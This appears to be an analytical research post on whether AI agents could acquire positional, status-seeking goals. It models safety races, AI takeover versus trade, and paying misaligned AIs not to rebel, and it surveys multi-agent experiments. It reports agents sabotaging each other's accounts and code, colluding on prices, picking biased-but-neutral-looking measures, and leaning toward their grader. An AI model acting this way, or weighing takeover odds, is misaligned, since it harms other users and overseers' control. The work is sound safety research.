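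Armstrong and colleagues suggest that AI teams might agree to be safer than they would be if each acted alone. With two equally matched teams and a safety level of s, each team's expected utility is s(2 − e)/2. When e is 1, both teams gain from every increase in safety. When e is 2, expected utility is zero at every safety level, because greater safety raises both teams' chances of success by the same amount. Two purely difference-based teams therefore have no reason to sign a safety agreement, even one that would remove all risk of disaster. Frank's argument for arms control also depends on both sides wanting something besides position, such as the consumption they give up to pay for arms.

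### Keeping an agreement

A positional agent also has more reason to break an agreement. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, the players lose 3 each if they always cooperate and 15 each if they always defect.

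Suppose they play indefinitely and each will stop cooperating for good if the other ever defects. Whether cooperation lasts depends on their discount factor, γ. Players with absolute goals will keep cooperating if γ is at least 0.2. With a β of 0.5, γ has to be at least 0.73, because the defector also gains from its partner's loss of 10 and suffers less when both later do worse. With a β of 0.9, γ has to be at least 0.96, and with a β of 1, cooperation always breaks down.

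The threat of future defection deters cheating only if the two sides will deal with each other again. According to the post, if one side can eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no second round. A sufficiently powerful AI agent could be in this position, whether its goal was absolute or positional. It would then keep an agreement only if its partner was worth more to it alive than eliminated.

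### Trading instead of seizing power

The researcher Matthew Barnett responded to Carlsmith's account of when an AI would try to take over the world by pointing to the benefits of trade. Barnett doesn't deny that AI systems may be highly capable and have goals that differ from ours. But he argues that an AI that wanted paperclips could get rich lawfully by selling its services, then buy an enormous number of paperclips. He thinks a violent takeover would be wasteful and could fail, since both people and other AI systems would resist it. He adds that people with different values already live side by side, and that violent takeover attempts would be much more common if different values were enough to cause them.

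Another commenter replied that the same considerations applied to early humans and Neanderthals, who could have traded, yet the Neanderthals died out. Barnett agreed that the stronger of two populations sometimes displaces the weaker, but denied that this happens by default.

His argument works best for absolute goals. Trade also makes the AI's customers richer, which matters to a positional agent that compares itself with them but not to a paperclip maker. The positional agent could still trade. If people have absolute goals, they will accept any deal that benefits them, so the AI only needs to gain more than β times what they gain. Even an AI that cared only about the difference between what it has and what they have could trade with them if it got more than half of the benefit. If people also worry about the AI getting ahead of them, for instance because they fear what it would do next,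 fewer deals are possible because they will reject those that give the AI too much of the benefit.

The waste of war deters a positional agent less than it deters an agent that cares only about how much it has. Suppose an AI and humanity hold 10 units each. The AI can trade, or it can fight a war that destroys half of all units and leaves the winner with the remaining 10. The table shows how likely the AI must be to win before it prefers war.

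| The AI's goal | Trade leaves the AI with 16 and people with 18 | Trade leaves the AI with 18 and people with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Never fights | Never fights |
| Mixed, β = 0.5 | 80% | Never fights |
| Difference-based | 40% | 60% |

The absolute agent wouldn't fight even if it were certain to win, because winning would leave it with only 10 units. The difference-based agent doesn't mind that victory would leave it poorer than trade, as long as people end up with nothing. The risk of losing still matters to it, so Barnett's point about resistance applies to it too. The terms of trade also matter more to it. A change of 2 units in each side's holdings raises the chance of victory it needs from 40% to 60%. The same change is enough to keep the agent with the mixed goal from fighting at all.

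Lawful growth can be slow to satisfy a positional agent. Suppose an AI starts with 10 units and grows by 20% a year, while people start with 100 and grow by 5%. The AI overtakes them in the eighteenth year. If its goal is share-based, its score improves every year, so it has good reason to be patient. An AI with a difference-based goal falls further behind for the first seven years, because 5% of 100 is more than 20% of 10. It would need to care about the distant future to prefer lawful growth to a takeover with a reasonable chance of success.

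Barnett thinks a peaceful takeover, in which AI systems lawfully come to own almost everything, would be much better than a violent one and perhaps not very bad. Others worry that AI systems might later use legitimate means to take away people's rights or reduce their numbers. If a positional AI still compared itself with people once it was ahead, it would have a reason to do this that an AI with an absolute goal lacks.

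### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes paying misaligned AI systems for their work so that they have something to lose. But some systems would demand too much. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would refuse any payment smaller than half the universe.

If rebellion only redistributes resources, a positional goal doesn't change the share an AI would need in order not to rebel. An AI that wants the largest lead over humanity also needs more than half. But rebellion may also destroy resources, in which case an AI with an absolute goal would accept a smaller share. If rebellion would destroy half of all resources whoever won, that AI would settle for just over 25% of the universe. An AI with a β of 0.5 would need 42%, and an AI with a difference-based goal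 would still need 50%.

Forethought's solution is to train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Its main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to this AI than owning a thousand dollars. Suppose it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

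An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work. The AI shouldn't be too risk-averse, because it might then steal $10 with near certainty when it could have earned much more by cooperating. The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid. Forethought therefore expects the scheme to work best on systems that are powerful but not yet overwhelmingly so. These systems could help align their successors.

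This utility function describes an absolute goal because it depends only on the AI's own wealth. An AI might instead be risk-averse about its lead over someone else. If w in the same function is the AI's lead over its owner, and the owner's wealth is the same whether the AI cooperates or rebels and fails, the necessary offer is still $394. But an AI's work normally makes its owner richer. In an illustrative calculation, no offer is large enough if cooperation would leave the owner more than about $2 better off after paying the AI.

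This is because the function limits the value of being ahead but not the harm of being behind. If the owner breaks the promise, the AI is further behind than if it had rebelled and failed, because its work has enriched the owner. No payment can make up for that risk. Trust helps a lot, since an AI that was 99% sure of payment could accept a deal that earned its owner up to about $391. But a useful AI would probably earn its owner more than that.

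The comparison matters less if the AI compares itself with the average person, because a gain of $2 for each person in the world is about $16 billion in total. If training gave an AI exactly the goal that Forethought recommends, it wouldn't care about its owner's wealth at all. Forethought doesn't expect training to be that precise, and argues that a general preference for safe, modest payments would be enough. But that preference might not be enough for an AI that compares itself with its owner.

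Positional concern could also make payment more effective. Forethought considers copies of an AI that value payments to other copies as much as payments to themselves, and copies that don't care about them at all. It recommends paying every copy, which works in both cases, but doesn't discuss copies that would mind the others being paid. Suppose each copy has the same risk-averse function, applied to its lead over the average of the other copies. If all of them cooperate, equal pay gives none of them a lead, so the money is worth nothing to them. But a copy that rebelled alone and failed would fall behind the copies that had stayed and been paid. With the same probabilities as before, offering each copy about $109 would be enough to deter it from rebelling alone, compared with $394 for an AI with an absolute goal. This works only if each copy expects the others to stay. If they all rebelled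 together and shared the proceeds equally, none would fall behind, and the payments would no longer deter them.

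## Whether AI agents would acquire positional motives

The calculations so far assume that an agent already has a positional goal. It could get one in three main ways. Someone could instruct it to beat its competitors, as Andon Labs does in the vending arena. Its developers could keep the versions that do better than others, which might favour versions that want to be ahead. Or it could pick up a concern for status from the human writing it learns from.

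An instruction is the easiest of these to undo, since an agent that competes only because of its prompt should stop when someone changes the prompt. If training has given an agent its own motive to compete, it may do so in tasks where nobody asked it to, and may give up some of its gains to stay ahead. Most experiments on language models can't separate these two cases, because their prompts describe a contest.

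### Instructions to win

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the same debates with and without a competitive prompt. Four language models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) proposed answers over several rounds and could read each other's earlier proposals. The competitive prompt described the debate as a zero-sum game with one winner and included a threat to remove the loser from the platform. In another version, a judge also commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

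Another model rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and flattery. Higher scores in the table mean more of this behaviour.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive prompt | Competitive prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

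Competition also lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 24% to 20% and the factuality score of the persuasive essays from 0.50 to 0.26.

The prompt clearly caused the change, because without it the agents did little more than boast. This suggests that they were following instructions rather than acting on a motive of their own. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a rank-based goal, since an agent that only wanted to stay on the platform would have had the same reason to compete. A cleaner test would compare agents threatened with removal for falling below a fixed standard with agents threatened with removal for losing to other agents.

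Ma and colleagues repeated the competitive debates with ten agents, and the scores were lower on all three tasks (0.11, 0.89 and 0.92). Agents that want a lead over the average also compete less hard when they have more rivals. However, the larger groups included six models that weren't in the smaller ones, and these models may have been more polite.

Models don't always adopt the goal in their prompt. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent was told to maximise its own payoff and could make a query that benefited the group. When the query would leave the agent worse off, Anthropic's Fable still made it in 97.9% of decisions and Opus in 46.3%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. If a model helps others when its assigned goal gives it no reason to, it may also not fully adopt a positional goal when told to beat them.

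In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they could not communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Agents with absolute goals have good reason to do this, as the price game between two vending agents showed.

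In the vending arena, each agent's mission was to make more money than the others, yet Claude Opus 5 also moved towards coordinating prices. Two agents that only wanted a lead over each other would gain nothing from coordinating. With more agents, some could collude at the expense of the rest. Opus 5 may therefore have been trying to outrank the others, or it may also have cared about the money itself.

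### Sabotage without a positional goal

Anthropic also found severe sabotage among agents that had no instruction to outrank anyone. It told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed, but they soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. Over four hours, agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

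These agents had absolute but incompatible goals. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would favour Rust but seem neutral. Even so, agents that cared most about beating the others would have had less reason to accept defeat.

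Agents can also harm others just by coordinating badly. Besides their experiment on shared computing budgets, Paliskara and colleagues tested personal assistants that ordered food or booked lodging for a group. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order or booking in a way that violated the request.

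Many of the users' agents hadn't read the request, so this isn't clear evidence of rivalry between them. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in the text it could use in only 47% to 67%. In reruns of failed cases with Claude Opus 5, agents honoured the request 73% of the time when they were blocked from ordering until they had read their messages, and 46% of the time without the block.

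An agent that sabotages others may have an absolute goal, or may not realise what it is doing. It would give better evidence of a positional motive if it knowingly gave up something it wanted in order to leave another agent with less, even though this brought it no later advantage.

### Selection in small populations

Developers could get a positional agent without intending to, if they keep whichever agents do best against each other. This idea comes from Schaffer (1988), who extended the biological theory of evolutionary stability from infinite to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. He showed that in a finite population, an individual with a stable strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

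The build-or-sabotage game shows why. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from Schaffer's paper. Suppose n agents meet in random pairs, and all of them build except one. The saboteur always meets a builder, so it earns 2. A builder earns 3 when it meets another builder but only 1 when it meets the saboteur, which happens with probability 1/(n − 1). The builders' average payoff is therefore

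3 − 2/(n − 1)

| Agents in the population | Saboteur's payoff | Builders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 101 | 2 | 2.98 |

An agent that sabotages a rival always earns less than it would have by building. But with only two agents, the saboteur hurts its rival more than itself, so it ends up with the higher payoff, and sabotage spreads if agents with higher payoffs leave more copies. With three agents, the saboteur breaks even relative to its rivals. In a larger population, it harms too small a fraction of its rivals to make up for what it gave up by not building.

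Sabotage can spread in larger populations if it is more destructive. A saboteur that destroys ten units for each unit it gives up has an advantage in populations of up to ten. The same threshold applies to a difference-based agent choosing between sabotage and raising its own holdings. Selection in a small population can therefore produce agents that act as though they wanted a lead over the average, even if none of them wants one.

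### Who competes with whom

Schaffer's effect depends on whether the agents a saboteur harms are the same ones it competes with for survival. Suppose a developer runs ten simulations with two agents each, and only one of the 20 agents is a saboteur. The saboteur earns 2, its partner earns 1, and the 18 builders in the other simulations earn 3 each. The saboteur survives if the developer keeps the higher earner from each pair, but not if the developer keeps the ten highest earners overall.

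Even training on absolute performance can reward sabotage if the sabotage gets an agent more for itself. Otherwise, training rewards sabotage only if the agent is ranked against others whose scores it can affect. Oesterheld's proposal to divide tournament entrants into two groups works because agents are then no longer ranked against those whose scores they can affect. The table applies this condition to several ways of training or choosing AI systems.

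| Setting | Does it rank the agent against others? | Can the agent affect their scores? | Does it reward sabotage for rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in a two-player game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A leaderboard of separate tests | Yes | No | No |
| Training on final ranks in the vending arena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate answers scored against each other | Yes | No | No |
| A shared workplace with a fixed standard for each agent | No | Yes | No |

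In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, and it wins only if its opponent loses. However, a program that learns Go this way doesn't necessarily acquire a positional motive. In a constant-sum game like Go, the moves that win the most games also make the opponent lose the most games. Training therefore can't distinguish a program that wants to win from one that wants its opponent to lose. They would behave differently only in a new situation where both players could gain.

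Leaderboards reward rank too, but a model that takes a test by itself can't lower another model's score. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, is slightly closer to direct competition. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. Choosing a variant by its rating favours one whose answers people like. A variant could try to win votes by belittling the other answer, but it couldn't make that answer worse.

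### Answers that compete without meeting

Scoring answers against each other is now a common part of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward. In group-normalised methods, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's "advantage" is then

A = (r − m) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these numbers, so the method seems to train the model to care only about its lead.

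The model writes each answer separately, so one answer can't lower another's reward. If it could, training would favor doing so. For example, if the answer with a reward of 6 cut the best answer's reward from 8 to 4, its own advantage would rise from 0.45 to 1.41. As it is, an answer can increase its advantage only by earning a higher reward, which is also what an agent with an absolute goal would try to do. This would change if several attempts ran on the same computer and one could delete another's files.

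The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how behaviours spread under one such method, called GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers and has an average advantage of Ā, then training on one batch of answers strengthens it by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The report's scatter plot of predicted and actual gains in reward covers 318 training runs. A behaviour spreads only if the model already shows it sometimes and it tends to appear in better answers. Trying to sabotage answers that the model can't reach would waste effort, so its advantage would be zero or negative.

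A competitive motive could still spread by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. When the trait of each answer stays fixed, the equation is

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's answers have a competitive tone. If training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the share with a competitive tone rises from 50% to 60%. The tone might have done nothing to earn the reward. It would spread even if the answers were better for some unrelated reason, such as more careful reasoning.

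Selection doesn't have to involve ranking. In the model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), people keep or discard each copy of an agent according to whether they reward that copy's own actions, so a copy gains nothing by making another fail. The copies face a different danger. They are all in the same situation, and if they all take an action that people don't reward, none survives.

### Four mechanisms for spite

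The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, proposes four ways in which training could produce spite. Some of these could also produce a wish to be ahead of others.

AI agents could become spiteful if spite is a direct proxy for reward in training. If training ranks agents and keeps only the one with the highest score, an agent that harms the others is more likely to be kept. Such training seems at least as likely to produce a positional goal as a spiteful one, because it favours an agent when the others score lower, whether or not they mind. Training in which agents do best by harming each other could favour spite even without a ranking.

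Spite can also work as a commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver clearly enjoys seeing the other hurt, even if it means crashing, the other will probably swerve. Training on many such games could reward agents for motives that make their threats believable, but only if other agents can recognise those motives. A purely positional goal could have the same effect, because a crash leaves the drivers level, just as a disaster did for the teams racing to build AI.

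Agents may also learn spite from people. A model that learns from someone who often retaliates without gaining anything may come to want revenge. In the remaining mechanism, a motive that was useful in training generalises to cases where it does only harm. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, they never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being too harsh.

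The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities. These changes would remove the pressure from ranking, but not the pressure from commitment or imitation. The group acknowledges that it is very unclear whether motives formed early in training would last if the agent later became misaligned. It also names excessive concern for status as a motive that could make conflict worse and that developers might be able to prevent.

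### Competition between developers

Selection may also take place in the market. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers and among AI agents will favour agents with selfish traits, as *Fixed or just hidden?* notes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a broad survey of how interactions between AI systems could go wrong, also lists selection pressures as a risk factor.

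But a selfish agent can have a purely absolute goal, so selfishness doesn't imply a positional motive. Hendrycks's argument therefore mostly supports the general case that AI agents will seek power. To get from selfishness to a positional motive, we would need something like Schaffer's effect, which is strongest when there are few competitors. This condition may fit the most advanced AI developers better than the market for AI agents, where thousands of agents could compete for the same work.

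*Fixed or just hidden?* also sets out the limits of the analogy with evolution. As in natural selection, behaviours vary, earn different rewards and persist if they earn more. But a model has no genes and doesn't reproduce, and training can create new behaviours instead of relying on blind mutations. Different behaviours also depend on the same internal parameters, so selection for one can change another. This makes it harder to predict what competition will produce. For example, training a model to win games might make it more competitive elsewhere, even if nothing outside the games rewards competitiveness.

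Harmful agents don't always win. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put language models in a tournament that tested whether they would give up ethical standards under economic pressure. The two models that it classed as behaving safely, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, won. This is only one tournament, and it doesn't show that safe behaviour caused their success. But this result and Klunover's knockout tournament, which doves can win, are both counterexamples to the idea that competition must reward the least scrupulous agents.

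### From wanting reward to wanting rank

None of these arguments establishes that training would leave an agent with a motive rather than just a useful habit. The best evidence on this question concerns reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to come to seek reward, because a wish for reward is useful in every task, while a habit learned for one task may not be.

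Apollo Research and OpenAI have also tested models for this motive. They train a model on invented documents that describe the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users, then check whose preferences it follows. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by 33% on average, and by 86% after researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in its reward. But ordinary training may not have this effect on every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

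A reward-seeker that cares only about its own reward has an absolute goal. If its reward depends on rank, it will want to rank highly, but only as a means to reward. The same is often true of what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a "deployment influence seeker", an AI that wants developers to select it so that it can influence what AI systems do once they are in use. Such an AI would compete with other candidates if a company deployed only one of them, but not if the company deployed every candidate that met a fixed standard and gave each the same influence.

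Researchers could run a similar test for positional motives. They could teach one copy of a model that its grader ranks it against other agents, and another copy that its grader uses a fixed standard. They could then give both copies a task with no grader and let them sacrifice some of their own points to reduce another agent's score. If only the first copy did so, it would have carried a concern for rank into a task that did not reward it. Researchers would also have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning to tell whether ordinary training had produced the concern.

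### Copying human rivalry

Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of envy and rivalry. If a model reproduced the average answer in the Costa Rican survey, its β for income would be 0.40. It might also copy human mistakes about competition. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that human negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain comes at the other's expense. A model that learned this mistake might turn down profitable deals even if it didn't care about its position. On the other hand, the group notes that few people want to hurt others regardless of the circumstances.

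In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how many points they and another model would get. The table shows one set of options. The last column is an illustrative calculation of the relative weight that would make each option best for an agent with a mixed goal.

| Option | Own points | Other's points | Lead | Best if β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | Below 0.17 |
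| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | Above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 kept choosing B, which gives up one point to turn a deficit into a lead. That choice is consistent with the Costa Rican average, but also with much smaller and larger weights. Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that imposed heavy losses on the other model, even when this lowered its own score. In another set of options, a Qwen 3 model gave up four points to lower the other model's score after that model had made an aggressive move.

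These choices look positional, but the prompts encouraged them. They described the task as a 100-point evaluation and later included whether the model was ahead or behind, and by how much. Claude gave up a slightly higher score for a two-point lead, and explained that the advantage was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". It may have inferred that its rank mattered to the people testing it. Qwen's choice could also have been revenge.

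The summary scores are harder to interpret than the choices. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe one score as a measure of how much a model puts its own points first, but under their formula it rises when the model takes fewer points. They also say that, in the table's options, more points for the model mean a larger lead, when they actually mean a smaller one. The eight models they tested were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

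The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about envy. The models mostly denied envy when asked directly, but they reported distress averaging between 4.7 and 6.7 out of 7 in a questionnaire about being outperformed by another model. The questions invited them to describe how they felt about losing, so the answers may only show that the models can play an envious person.

### Preferences that change with the wording

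Psychologists measure social value orientation, which is how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. A person with a competitive orientation wants to maximise how far their own outcomes exceed other people's, which corresponds to a difference-based goal. A model with a stable orientation of this kind should give similar answers when the same question is phrased differently.

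Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models, including several versions of GPT-5, a standard test of social value orientation. The results changed with the prompt and the order of the options. Saponara and colleagues concluded that the answers were closer to profiles produced by the task than to stable, human-like preferences.

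The models also played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass the decision to the other player. The pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. A player who ends the game takes 75% of the pot and leaves 25% for the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with a fair split at the end, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the larger share from the third turn onwards.

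In a game where two players alternate between taking and passing, taking early doesn't show that an agent has a positional motive. A player who takes on the first turn gets 30 units and leaves the other player 10. If she passes and the other player takes on the next turn, she gets 20 and the other player gets 60. An agent that expects the other player to take next will therefore take at once, whether it wants as many units as possible or wants to be ahead. A better test would let an agent give up some of its own units to reduce the other player's.

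*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports such a test. Each player decided how much to put into a shared pot and could then pay to punish others. In the human experiment used for comparison, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Many models punished the players who had contributed most, sometimes in the first round, before anyone could have been taking revenge.

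This pattern doesn't fit a rank-based goal very well, though it might seem like clear evidence of a wish to pull others down. If everyone gets an equal share of the pot, the players who contributed most end up with the least, so a player who wanted to be first should punish those who contributed little. The pattern also reversed between some models of different sizes and changed considerably when the researchers called the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" without changing its effect.

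*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) examined the reasons models gave as well as their choices. Models played bosses and workers, or kings and peasants, who drew on a common resource, and the researchers classified their reasoning as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. In every condition, a model reasoned less prosocially as a leader than as a subordinate. But the published percentages cover only prosocial reasoning, so it is unclear whether leaders wanted more for themselves or a wider lead over others.

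A prompt can shift these preferences in either direction. When Saponara and colleagues told models to act like particular people from their human experiment, the models were usually less likely to end the game early when the profile was more prosocial. The instructions brought the models' choices closer to people's by an average of 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other. A developer could therefore use a prompt to make a model more or less competitive for a task without changing its training, although many of the models kept some of their usual behaviour.
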